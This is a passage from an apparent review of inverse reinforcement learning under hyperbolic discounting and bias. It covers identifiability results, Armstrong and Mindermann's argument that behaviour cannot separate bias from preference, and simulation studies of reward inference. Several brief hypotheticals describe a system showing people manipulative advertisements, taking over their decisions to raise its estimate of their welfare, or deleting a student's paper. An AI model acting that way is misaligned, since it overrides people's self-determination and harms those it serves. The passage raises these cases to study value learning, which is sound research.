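Collecting more varied behaviour can also narrow down the candidates. In the detour example, suppose the payment of 100 arrives two steps after entering instead of one. At a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is then worth −95 + 0.9025 × 100 = −4.75, so a woman who was indifferent to it will now avoid it. Without the payments, she would still be indifferent. Her behaviour in the second environment therefore distinguishes two candidates that her behaviour in the first could not.

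Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. An observer can recover a reward function up to a constant by seeing how people act on it in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to be different enough, in terms of transition probabilities and discount factors. In these results the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state, so the ambiguity about redistribution does not arise.

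Differences in patience can mislead an observer who is unaware of them, but an observer who knows people's discount factors can use those differences to learn more about their rewards. Reward terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.95 do not cancel at 0.90, so the observer can identify these terms by comparing two people who share a reward function but differ in patience. Such people are hard to find, and their discount factors are even harder to establish with confidence.

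*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines what happens when the discount factors are unknown. The researchers simulated several experts who shared a reward function but had different discount factors, then searched a grid for combinations of discount factors that some reward function could reconcile with the behaviour. Across the domains they designed, only the true discount factors worked, so the behaviour was enough to identify them. But in a toy domain with two experts, every pair of discount factors worked, each with its own reward function, and about 40 per cent of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. Behaviour from two experts can therefore be quite uninformative about the rewards when the discount factors are unknown, although it is enough to recover the rewards when they are known.

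An observer may not need to recover the reward function fully. If he only wants one that leads to good decisions in new environments, he can accept any ambiguity that doesn't affect decisions there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that covers IRL alongside economists' models of sequential choice, cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee such transfer even when the reward function remains partly unknown.

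In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which demonstrations are given. Their algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. They prove that the loss from acting on the learned rewards shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward function. This is useful when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, as when a robotics laboratory varies the weight of the objects that a skilled operator handles.

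The method's value for people with unknown or inconsistent discounting is less clear. Villin and colleagues assume a task of fixed length with no discounting, a demonstrator who is optimal apart from noise of a known temperature, and rewards that are a bounded combination of known features. The bound at least rules out hidden rewards of unlimited size. They also extend their guarantees to demonstrators who do not fit the model, with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. This would be useful for someone whose lapses are rare or do little harm. But the guarantee would allow a large error for the naive woman at the gym, who ends up with −1 when the best plan, without discounting, would have brought her 13.

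## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

In all the results so far, the observer had a definite behavioural model, whether right or wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer without such a model cannot determine both a person's biases and their preferences from behaviour alone, however much of it is recorded. They also argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help.

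### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into her reward function, R, and her *planner*, p. The planner is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases, forgetfulness and way of discounting. Together they produce her policy, π = p(R). For the woman who buys a gym membership and goes home, p is naive hyperbolic planning, and R is her rewards for buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits.

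They too assume that the observer already knows her complete policy. He only has to split π into p and R.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so it produces π from any R. The woman at the gym might want to be fit, to be ill, or to own as many memberships as possible, and for each of these goals, some planner would produce what she does.

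An observer who reasons with probabilities has the same problem. To calculate how likely a person's behaviour is under a given reward function R, he has to average over the possible planners. This requires a prior probability for each planner, which he cannot get from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

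Watching her in more environments could resolve some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not this one, because a planner that ignores the reward function can match whatever she does in the new environments too.

A helper who cannot narrow down R at all also has no safe action. Armstrong and Mindermann measure his failure by *regret*, the difference between the best outcome he could have achieved and the one he did. They adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives him at least half of the greatest possible regret.

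The gym example shows where the half comes from. Without discounting, the woman's best path is worth 13 and her worst is worth −1, a gap of 14. Under −R, which reverses the sign of every reward, the best and worst paths swap places. A helper who sends her straight home loses 13 if R is right and 1 if −R is right. One who gets her to exercise loses nothing under R and 14 under −R. Whichever path he chooses, the two losses add up to 14, so one of them is at least 7, half the gap. He can keep both to 7 by tossing a coin between the best path and the worst.

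This result alone is not very worrying, because it assumes nothing about planners, and similar theorems apply to every kind of learning. Scientists get around those theorems by favouring simple explanations, which seems to rule out a planner whose output does not depend on what the person wants.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. An observer could use this measure to choose the simplest pair (p, R) that fits a person's behaviour. However, three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, fit any policy and are nearly as simple as any fitting pair can be.

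| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The woman who buys a membership and goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Produces π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Gets exactly what she wants at every step |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Does what she most dislikes at every step |

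The greedy pair matters most for discounting. Its planner is completely myopic, considering only the present step, and its reward function gives her 1 for buying the membership and 1 for going home. Someone who chooses 110 dollars over 100 from a month away, then takes the 100 on the day, likewise gets 1 for each choice. No preference reversal can count against this explanation, because the rewards attach to each situation separately and a situation can include everything that has happened so far. Each act satisfies a short-sighted preference for doing it, even if it is inconsistent with the one before. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make every decision of our lives the best one we could have made.

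These degenerate pairs are short because anyone can build them from any other pair that fits. A program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy, then define the degenerate pair in a few more lines. The greedy planner is a loop that picks the action with the largest reward, and its reward function checks whether an action is the one the policy would choose. So each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair that fits.

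An observer could try to exclude these pairs of planner and reward function by limiting their complexity. Limiting the reward function's complexity would not exclude the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting the planner's would not exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would not exclude them either, because the observer could divide all situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. This would not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Nor would it exclude the other two pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards.

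Even if he found a rule that excluded all of these, he would still have to choose between his preferred pair and its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they are almost the same length.

In the gym example, −R describes a woman who likes exercising, at 16, but dreads being fit, at −30, and −p is a planner that works against her wishes. Under −R, buying a membership and going home is worth 1, the best of the three paths, and she takes it while trying to reach the worst. A helper who accepted this description would leave her alone, while one who accepted the original would help her exercise, even though both would always make the same predictions about her behaviour.

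### How much rests on the conjecture

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language were designed so that the correct pair was the single character "0" and every other pair took a very long program, choosing the simplest pair would give the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which running a planner, flipping a sign and building the degenerate pairs all take little code. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. This seems a small weakness, because ordinary languages meet the condition and nobody could design a language to favour the correct pair without already knowing it.

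A larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair people would recognise as correct is longer than the degenerate pairs. The proofs establish only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a recognisable pair of planner and reward function is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs, mainly because it has to contain a great deal of information about bias. One example is the anchoring effect. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full description of someone's planner has to specify how strong this bias is, which goods it affects, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because two of them imply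 that the person never errs, and the anti-greedy one implies that she errs by the same amount every time.

They add that people's judgements of rationality vary too much for any simple rule to derive them from behaviour. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

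This suggests that the recognisable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The argument depends on whether that pair is longer than the shortest program that would reproduce the behaviour. If the brain works by running something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program as well, and would be slightly longer.

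Even a slight difference in complexity could be enough to favour one explanation over another. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight, so a ten-bit gap gives the shorter explanation odds of about a thousand to one. In physics, too, anyone can describe the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

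The case against simplicity is less complete than the paper's title implies, and the negative pair is harder to answer than the degenerate pairs. One of (p, R) and (−p, −R) may be a few bits shorter than the other, but nothing ensures that the shorter one is right. A planner and reward function found inside the shortest program also might not be the ones the person cares about. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue on their behalf.

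### A smoker who says he wants to quit

Time inconsistency is a more familiar example of the problem. A man smokes every evening. Each night, after his last cigarette, he says he wants to quit and throws away the rest of the packet, but the next evening he buys another. At least three explanations fit his behaviour.

A smoker who says one night that he won't smoke the next evening, and then does, may be present-biased. Suppose a cigarette gives him immediate pleasure worth 10 and does harm worth 15 to his later health, and he multiplies everything later by β = 0.6, with no other discounting. In the evening, smoking is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so he smokes. The night before, both the pleasure and the harm were in the future, so smoking was worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, and he meant what he said. With the bias removed from the calculation, each cigarette leaves him 5 worse off, so a helper should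 help him quit.

Alternatively, his tastes may change during the evening. Many people want coffee at breakfast but not at dinner, and this isn't considered weakness. If he likes smoking early in the evening and dislikes it late at night, and acts correctly on both tastes, there is no error to correct. A helper may still have to decide whether to serve the preference he has when he buys the packet or the one he has when he throws it away.

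The last possibility is that the smoker's reward function never changes but depends on his history. A cigarette is worth a lot to him after a day without one and nothing right after he has smoked one. He throws the packet away because he doesn't want a cigarette at that moment, just as someone who has eaten enough clears the table. On this account, a helper would serve him best by reminding him to keep the packet, since he will want it tomorrow.

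The difference between changing tastes and a reward that depends on history is partly a choice of description. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of hunger. We can say that a person's preference for eating comes and goes with hunger, or that the person has a permanent preference for eating when hungry. But whether the man needs help depends on whether his behaviour comes from present bias or from one of these kinds of preference.

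More observations cannot settle which explanation is right without assumptions about what people enjoy. Suppose the smoker pays for a box with a time lock and puts his cigarettes in it. Present bias explains this well if he is at least partly sophisticated. Changing tastes could also explain it, if late at night he dislikes the thought of smoking the next day. If his craving simply comes and goes, the observer would have to add that he enjoys buying boxes. Most people would find that far-fetched and rightly count it against the explanation, but they would be relying on what they already believe about the things people enjoy, which the record of his behaviour does not show.

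His announcement that he wants to quit is also part of the record of his behaviour. It is an honest report if he is present-biased, but if his only motive is a craving that comes and goes, it is just another action, perhaps one he takes because he enjoys making resolutions or because it pleases his wife.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Even a model that correctly predicts a smoker's behaviour in every hypothetical situation can be wrong about what he values. He might turn down a free and fully effective treatment because he is in denial about the harm, or because he is sure he would start again. A model which assumes that he values smoking would also predict this refusal, but the refusal doesn't justify offering him a cigarette.

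Behaviour is also hard to interpret because the observer is unsure of the man's beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on attributing goals and beliefs, notes that IRL methods generally take information about the environment as given, and that none tries to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the corresponding ambiguity in an AI agent's model of the world, and examines which actions the agent might take in new circumstances, given its past behaviour.

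An observer who ignores a person's bias can misjudge how much she values a future reward. Suppose a woman has nine days to do a tedious task. Doing it gives her a utility of −1 that day and 3 after the deadline, or slightly more if she finishes early. She weights future utility by β = 0.6 and is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will do the same tomorrow. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 0.6 × 3 = 0.8 to her, while doing it tomorrow seems worth 0.6 × (−1 + 3) = 1.2, so she puts it off for eight days and finishes it on the ninth. An observer who assumes she is rational apart from noise expects her to do the task at once if she cares about it. With each day's delay, he becomes more confident that the reward is worth less than 1 to her, so he has to treat her finishing the task as an accident.

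A trainee does dull exercises for 99 days in order to pass an examination on the hundredth. One model assumes that she enjoys the exercises, and it predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A second model assumes that she wants to pass, but it slightly underestimates how much practice she needs and predicts that she will take five days off, so it is correct on 95. An algorithm that selects models by predictive accuracy will choose the first, even though it is wrong about what she wants. If she then gets the chance to sit the examination early, that model will predict that she continues the exercises instead. The more distant a goal is, the smaller the share of observed behaviour that reveals it, and the more easily a small error about planning can make a model with the right goal less accurate than one with the wrong goal.

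Christiano reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. A machine can match an expert by copying the table, but to do better it needs a model of the expert's mistakes to identify which parts to discard, which is why he calls the error model "the main affair".

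He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Machine learning cannot find it in the usual way, because models are normally judged by their accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model reproduces human mistakes. He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but does not expect them to be enough for designing a city or running a company.

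A wrong error model can cause problems whether it overestimates or underestimates people's rationality. If a system assumes people are fully rational and shows them manipulative advertisements, it will conclude that they love the products they then buy. If it assumes they are irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann point out, it can usually raise its estimate of their welfare by making their decisions for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal framework does not penalise this because, as they acknowledge, it does not yet account for self-determination.

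### What has to come from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. The online essay *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between pairs (p, R) that produce the same policy, so observation cannot test them. For example, assuming that stated regret is accurate would resolve much of the uncertainty about the smoker's preferences.

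By this definition, IRL researchers have been making normative assumptions all along. Modelling someone as Boltzmann-rational means assuming that her most common choice in any situation is what she wants. Using exponential discounting means assuming that a preference reversal must reflect either noise or a change in the rewards. Using a naive hyperbolic model means assuming that the preferences she has before the rewards are close should carry some weight. These assumptions are all reasonable in some settings, but a good fit to behaviour does not justify any of them. Choosing among them when a person's choices conflict depends on ethics as much as on data.

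Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too. Yet people frequently judge one another irrational, and they often agree. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can also infer what somebody is trying to do even when the attempt fails, and can step in to help. If people reach the same verdicts from evidence that doesn't determine them, they must share assumptions that they did not get from the evidence.

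This reply seems right, and it is encouraging because most people hold these assumptions. But people agree most about easy cases, such as a man who walks into a glass door, and much less about smokers or gym members who stay at home.

Speech is also behaviour, so using it to pass these assumptions on to a machine runs into the same problem. The greedy pair can explain speech too: if a man says he regrets smoking, it assigns him a reward of 1 for saying so. Armstrong compares the problem to listening to a dishonest politician, whose words are evidence of something, though not of what they literally mean. An observer must first assume that people's statements about themselves are mostly sincere. That assumption gives him access to an enormous amount of information, including the whole of psychology and fiction.

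It is uncertain how much Armstrong has to assume, and he describes a hopeful and a gloomy possibility. A few labelled examples ("this is a bias", "people are at least weakly rational") may be enough for an algorithm to learn the distinction and then interpret the rest of human literature as people do. Or preferences and biases may share so much brain machinery that a few examples will not separate them, and the algorithm will misclassify cases as soon as it moves beyond the labelled ones. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Present bias may be closer still, since enjoying something intensely now and giving too much weight to the present both push a person towards the same choice.

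In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People's stated preferences tend to discount the future less than their choices do, so the difference might expose the bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions needed, as Martin claims, but not remove them. If the smoker's actions differ from what he approves of, someone still has to decide that his approval is closer to what he really prefers, when it might only reflect a wish to look sensible.

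Evidence from inside the person's head could also help, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different, so someone who could read the calculation could tell which it was. They would first have to know which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence, and a brain doesn't have the helpful variable names that a computer program may have.

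More recent work on learning from flawed behaviour has tended to accept the result and look for other sources of the missing information. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite it as the reason every method must either assume a behavioural model or learn one from examples in which the rewards are already known. They train a system on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows, provided the people it later observes behave in the same way as those it learned from.

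In a system of this kind, the labels are the normative assumption. They are easy to supply when an experimenter sets the task, such as moving an object to a given place. But labelling the smoker's evenings requires first deciding whether he wants to smoke.

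## Tests on simulated agents whose preferences are known

A programmer specifies what a simulated smoker values, so researchers don't have to judge whether the smoker wants to smoke. They can give an agent a reward function and a bias, record its behaviour, have an algorithm infer the rewards from that record, and measure how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter who wants to test an inference method on people must already know their true rewards. She would have to infer those too, and a mistaken assumption about people's biases would distort both the inference and the test. She also cannot recruit someone who discounts hyperbolically and has no other bias. Simulations avoid both problems, and they can show how large the errors are in fairly ordinary cases, which worst-case theorems do not.

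### Building a biased agent

The recursion for Q\* given earlier is the *Bellman equation*. A computer finds the optimal plan by applying it repeatedly until the values settle.

Chan and colleagues build biased agents by changing one part of this equation at a time. Replacing the maximum over the next actions with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann-rational agent. Distorting the probabilities gives an optimist, or an agent that overestimates its control over events. Three of the eight biases concern the future. One agent has a lower γ, another looks only h steps ahead, and a third discounts in a way that Chan and colleagues call hyperbolic.

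The third agent differs slightly from the hyperbolic discounters described so far. It adds the next reward to the value V of whatever follows, then divides the sum by 1 + kV. A single reward r that arrives after t steps is worth r/(1 + krt), which looks very similar to the usual curve. But the reciprocal of this value is 1/r + kt, so each extra step of delay adds k to the reciprocal whatever the size of the reward, and delaying two rewards equally never changes which one the agent prefers. An agent that takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow will also take 100 dollars in 30 days over 110 in 31. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object to this type of model because time enters it only through the size of the value. The results for this agent therefore apply to impatience but not to preference reversals.

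In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated agents that reverse their preferences. They followed the design of Evans and colleagues. The naive agent walks towards a large reward and gives in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.

### When a bias gives a preference away

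Chan and colleagues found that a biased agent can reveal more about its preferences than a perfectly rational one, as long as the observer knows the bias. They had expected the rational agent to be the easiest to learn from.

In the gym example, suppose an observer knows that a woman values buying a membership at −1 and exercising at −16, but not whether she values the benefits at 20 or 30. If she does not discount, going to the gym is worth 3 to her in the first case and 13 in the second. She goes either way, so her choice doesn't show the observer which value is right. If she has a discount factor of 0.7, going is worth −1 − 11.2 + 9.8 = −2.4 in the first case and −1 − 11.2 + 14.7 = 2.5 in the second. She goes only if the benefits are worth 30, so an observer who knows her discount factor can infer their value from her choice on a single evening.

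The advantage depends on what the observer is trying to find out. If the benefits might be worth 15 or 20, the patient woman goes to the gym only if they are worth 20, while the impatient one stays at home in both cases, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which value is right.

To see how often bias helps, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the type and strength of the bias, watched the agent for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated by Bayes' rule. The score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. If all 64 candidates were equally likely at first, an observer who learned nothing would score about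 4.16.

Seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the observer, given enough data, learned more than from the rational agent. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses. After 30 steps the most informative agent was an optimist, followed by one that exaggerated the role of chance and one with a moderate amount of Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias for this comparison, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Some short-sightedness can therefore help an observer, but these results don't show that people have a helpful amount.

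The results were much the same on a simulated frozen lake, a grid of 25 squares with holes to avoid and two rewards worth between 0 and 4. A rational agent detours around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing, so its route reveals the nearer reward's value.

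Their largest test used a simulated driver who wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars without losing speed. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss (1.39 if nothing is learned) | Similarity of inferred to true rewards (1 is perfect) | Result of driving by the inferred rewards (1 is optimal) |
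|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a different inference method, which Chan and colleagues started from the true weights, so they probably make the method look better than it is. The log losses show that the observer learns practically nothing from a driver who looks seven steps ahead, because that driver merges in much the same way whatever the weight on speed. A driver who looks three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed starts to overtake and goes off the road, and this bad driving lets the observer narrow four candidates to about two.

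Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent chooses between an action worth a positive whole number and an action worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever the number is, so its choices reveal nothing about the number. A Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 takes the first action about 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 and 88 per cent if it is worth 2, so its exact choice probabilities reveal the number. In practice, estimating those probabilities may take a great deal of data, since the agent would err only about once in 8,000 choices if the first action were worth 9, and about once in 22,000 if it were worth 10.

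One suggestion, presented partly as an opportunity, is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would work if the demonstrator could turn the bias on deliberately and report its strength. When people simply have the bias, an observer can get the same information from their behaviour only with the right model of the bias.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues repeated the inference assuming that every agent was Boltzmann-rational. In the random problems and the driving task, this often gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

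This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If an observer starts with a probability of 1/64 for the true reward function and lowers it to 1/1,000, the log loss rises from 4.2 to 6.9. On the frozen lake, a short-sighted agent walks to a poor reward because it does not look far enough ahead to consider the better one. An observer who assumes that it considered both concludes that the poor reward must be nearly as good, and becomes surer of this with each step the agent takes.

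A roughly correct model did much better. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually beat one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who assumed a short horizon when the agent actually had a low discount factor, or the reverse, did better than one using the Boltzmann model. This is encouraging for modelling human discounting, because nobody will know a person's exact γ or even the exact shape of their discount function.

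This result is consistent with the theorem that any error in γ, however small, removes every useful guarantee. The theorem depends on huge rewards that cancel out, and none of the 64 reward functions in these simulations could contain them. Each function had only three unknown rewards, and each reward took one of four modest values.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, state conditions under which a small modelling error causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. They first show that in any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. They construct this person by making her behaviour differ from the model at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else.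 They reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

Their positive result concerns a reward function with a list of unknown numbers, θ. It bounds the expected squared error in those numbers:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one

The divergence measures how much less probable the assumed model makes a person's actions, on average, than their real policy does. If a gym member exercises three-quarters of the time and the model predicts that she exercises half the time, the divergence is 0.13. As the model improves, the divergence falls, and the bound on the reward error falls in proportion.

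The constant c comes from the main condition, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, a plot of the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown rewards must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. They found a simple navigation task where the condition fails, and they warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce catastrophically wrong rewards without anyone noticing.

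This condition also excludes the cancelling payments. If two payments cancel for a person, making both larger leaves her behaviour unchanged, so the curve is flat in that direction and cannot bend. Hong and colleagues separately assume that only one set of rewards fits the person's behaviour best. Their optimistic conclusion and the pessimistic theorems can both be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about which rewards are possible.

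For a misjudged discount factor, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ is the assumed discount factor and γ₂ is the person's own. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 40. For comparison, the divergence was 0.13 when the model mistook three times in four for half the time. Reducing the error to 0.001 brings the limit down to about 1.6. The formula establishes that the damage shrinks with the error, but it says very little about how large the damage is.

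The simulations suggest that it is usually much smaller. Hong and colleagues placed an agent in three grids, each with lava, a distant goal worth an unknown amount above 1, and a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. They then gave the agent a discount factor that was too low, while the observer assumed the correct one.

In a simplified version, the observer mistakes the agent's impatience for a weak preference. Suppose the waypoint is worth 1 and the goal, three steps beyond it, is worth 1.5. An agent with γ = 0.8 values the goal at 1.5 × 0.512, or about 0.77, so it stops at the waypoint. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 expects the agent to go on if the goal is worth more than 1.17, so he concludes that the goal is worth less than that.

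In all three grids, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same happened when the agent underestimated how slippery the grid was, and in a harder game where the player lands a spacecraft and the observer infers the position of the landing pad.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then varied the observer's model from near-optimal play to the imitated human play, and the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily as the model came closer to the human one. This is reassuring about misjudgements of gravity, but in every one of these tests the observer had to infer only a single number, so there were no payments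 to cancel.

### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Since nobody can list all human biases in advance, Shah and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the paper so that she could write it again.

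Their network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the observed ones. To infer unknown rewards, they hold the trained network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network produces the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a method cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone would allow a planner that works against the person's wishes, so they also assume either that the observer knows the true rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, they train the network on the tasks with known rewards. In the second, they train it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

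They tested both methods on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewards or penalties, using 8,000 demonstrations from each kind of agent. The first method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000. The score is what a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

| Simulated agent | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann rationality | Network learns planner, some rewards known | Network learns planner, no rewards known | Exact near-optimal planner |
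|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Naive hyperbolic, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Myopic, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
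| Average of all 12 agents | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner helped little for the agents without noise. With some rewards known, it scored four or five points higher on the hyperbolic agents than assuming optimality did, and slightly lower on the myopic one. With no rewards known, the two methods differed by about a point at most. An exact planner that ignored the bias did better than either, because the network plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

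Their table supports this conclusion only for agents without noise. For a noisy hyperbolic agent, the method with some known rewards scored about 98, the Boltzmann assumption about 76, and the exact planner 48. The exact planner did badly because it treated random moves as deliberate. No column combines exact planning with the right amount of noise, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from learning the bias and how much from learning the noise. Chan and colleagues, who used exact planning in their smaller tests, see their own results as a measure of what a better planner could gain.

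The score is also lenient. An observer can do well just by finding the best square on the map, since a planner given this square can go there and stay. A hyperbolic discounter who eventually reaches that square reveals it, even if the observer gets everything else about the agent wrong.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after they had rearranged the walls. For the naive hyperbolic agent, the methods came out in exactly the opposite order:

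| Method | Correct predictions (%) | Score of inferred rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns planner and rewards with no further assumption | 71.1 | 2.6 |
| Learns planner, no rewards known, starts from optimality | 61.8 | 87.5 |
| Learns planner, some rewards known | 58.6 | 91.1 |
| Exact near-optimal planner | 24.9 | 96.1 |

The percentages of correct predictions are hard to interpret on their own, because many squares have several equally good moves. But a researcher who chose the method with the best predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were worthless. This is the same problem as in the example of the trainee and her examination, but we can detect it here because we know the true rewards.

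Of the two assumptions, knowing some of the rewards helped more with the hyperbolic agents. Schwarzer and colleagues' later system needs the same kind of information. The assumption that people plan alike in similar tasks is also strong, as Shah and colleagues admit, since people may have different habits for different tasks. Someone who procrastinates over exercise, for example, may pay bills promptly.

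### Inferring how far ahead an agent looks

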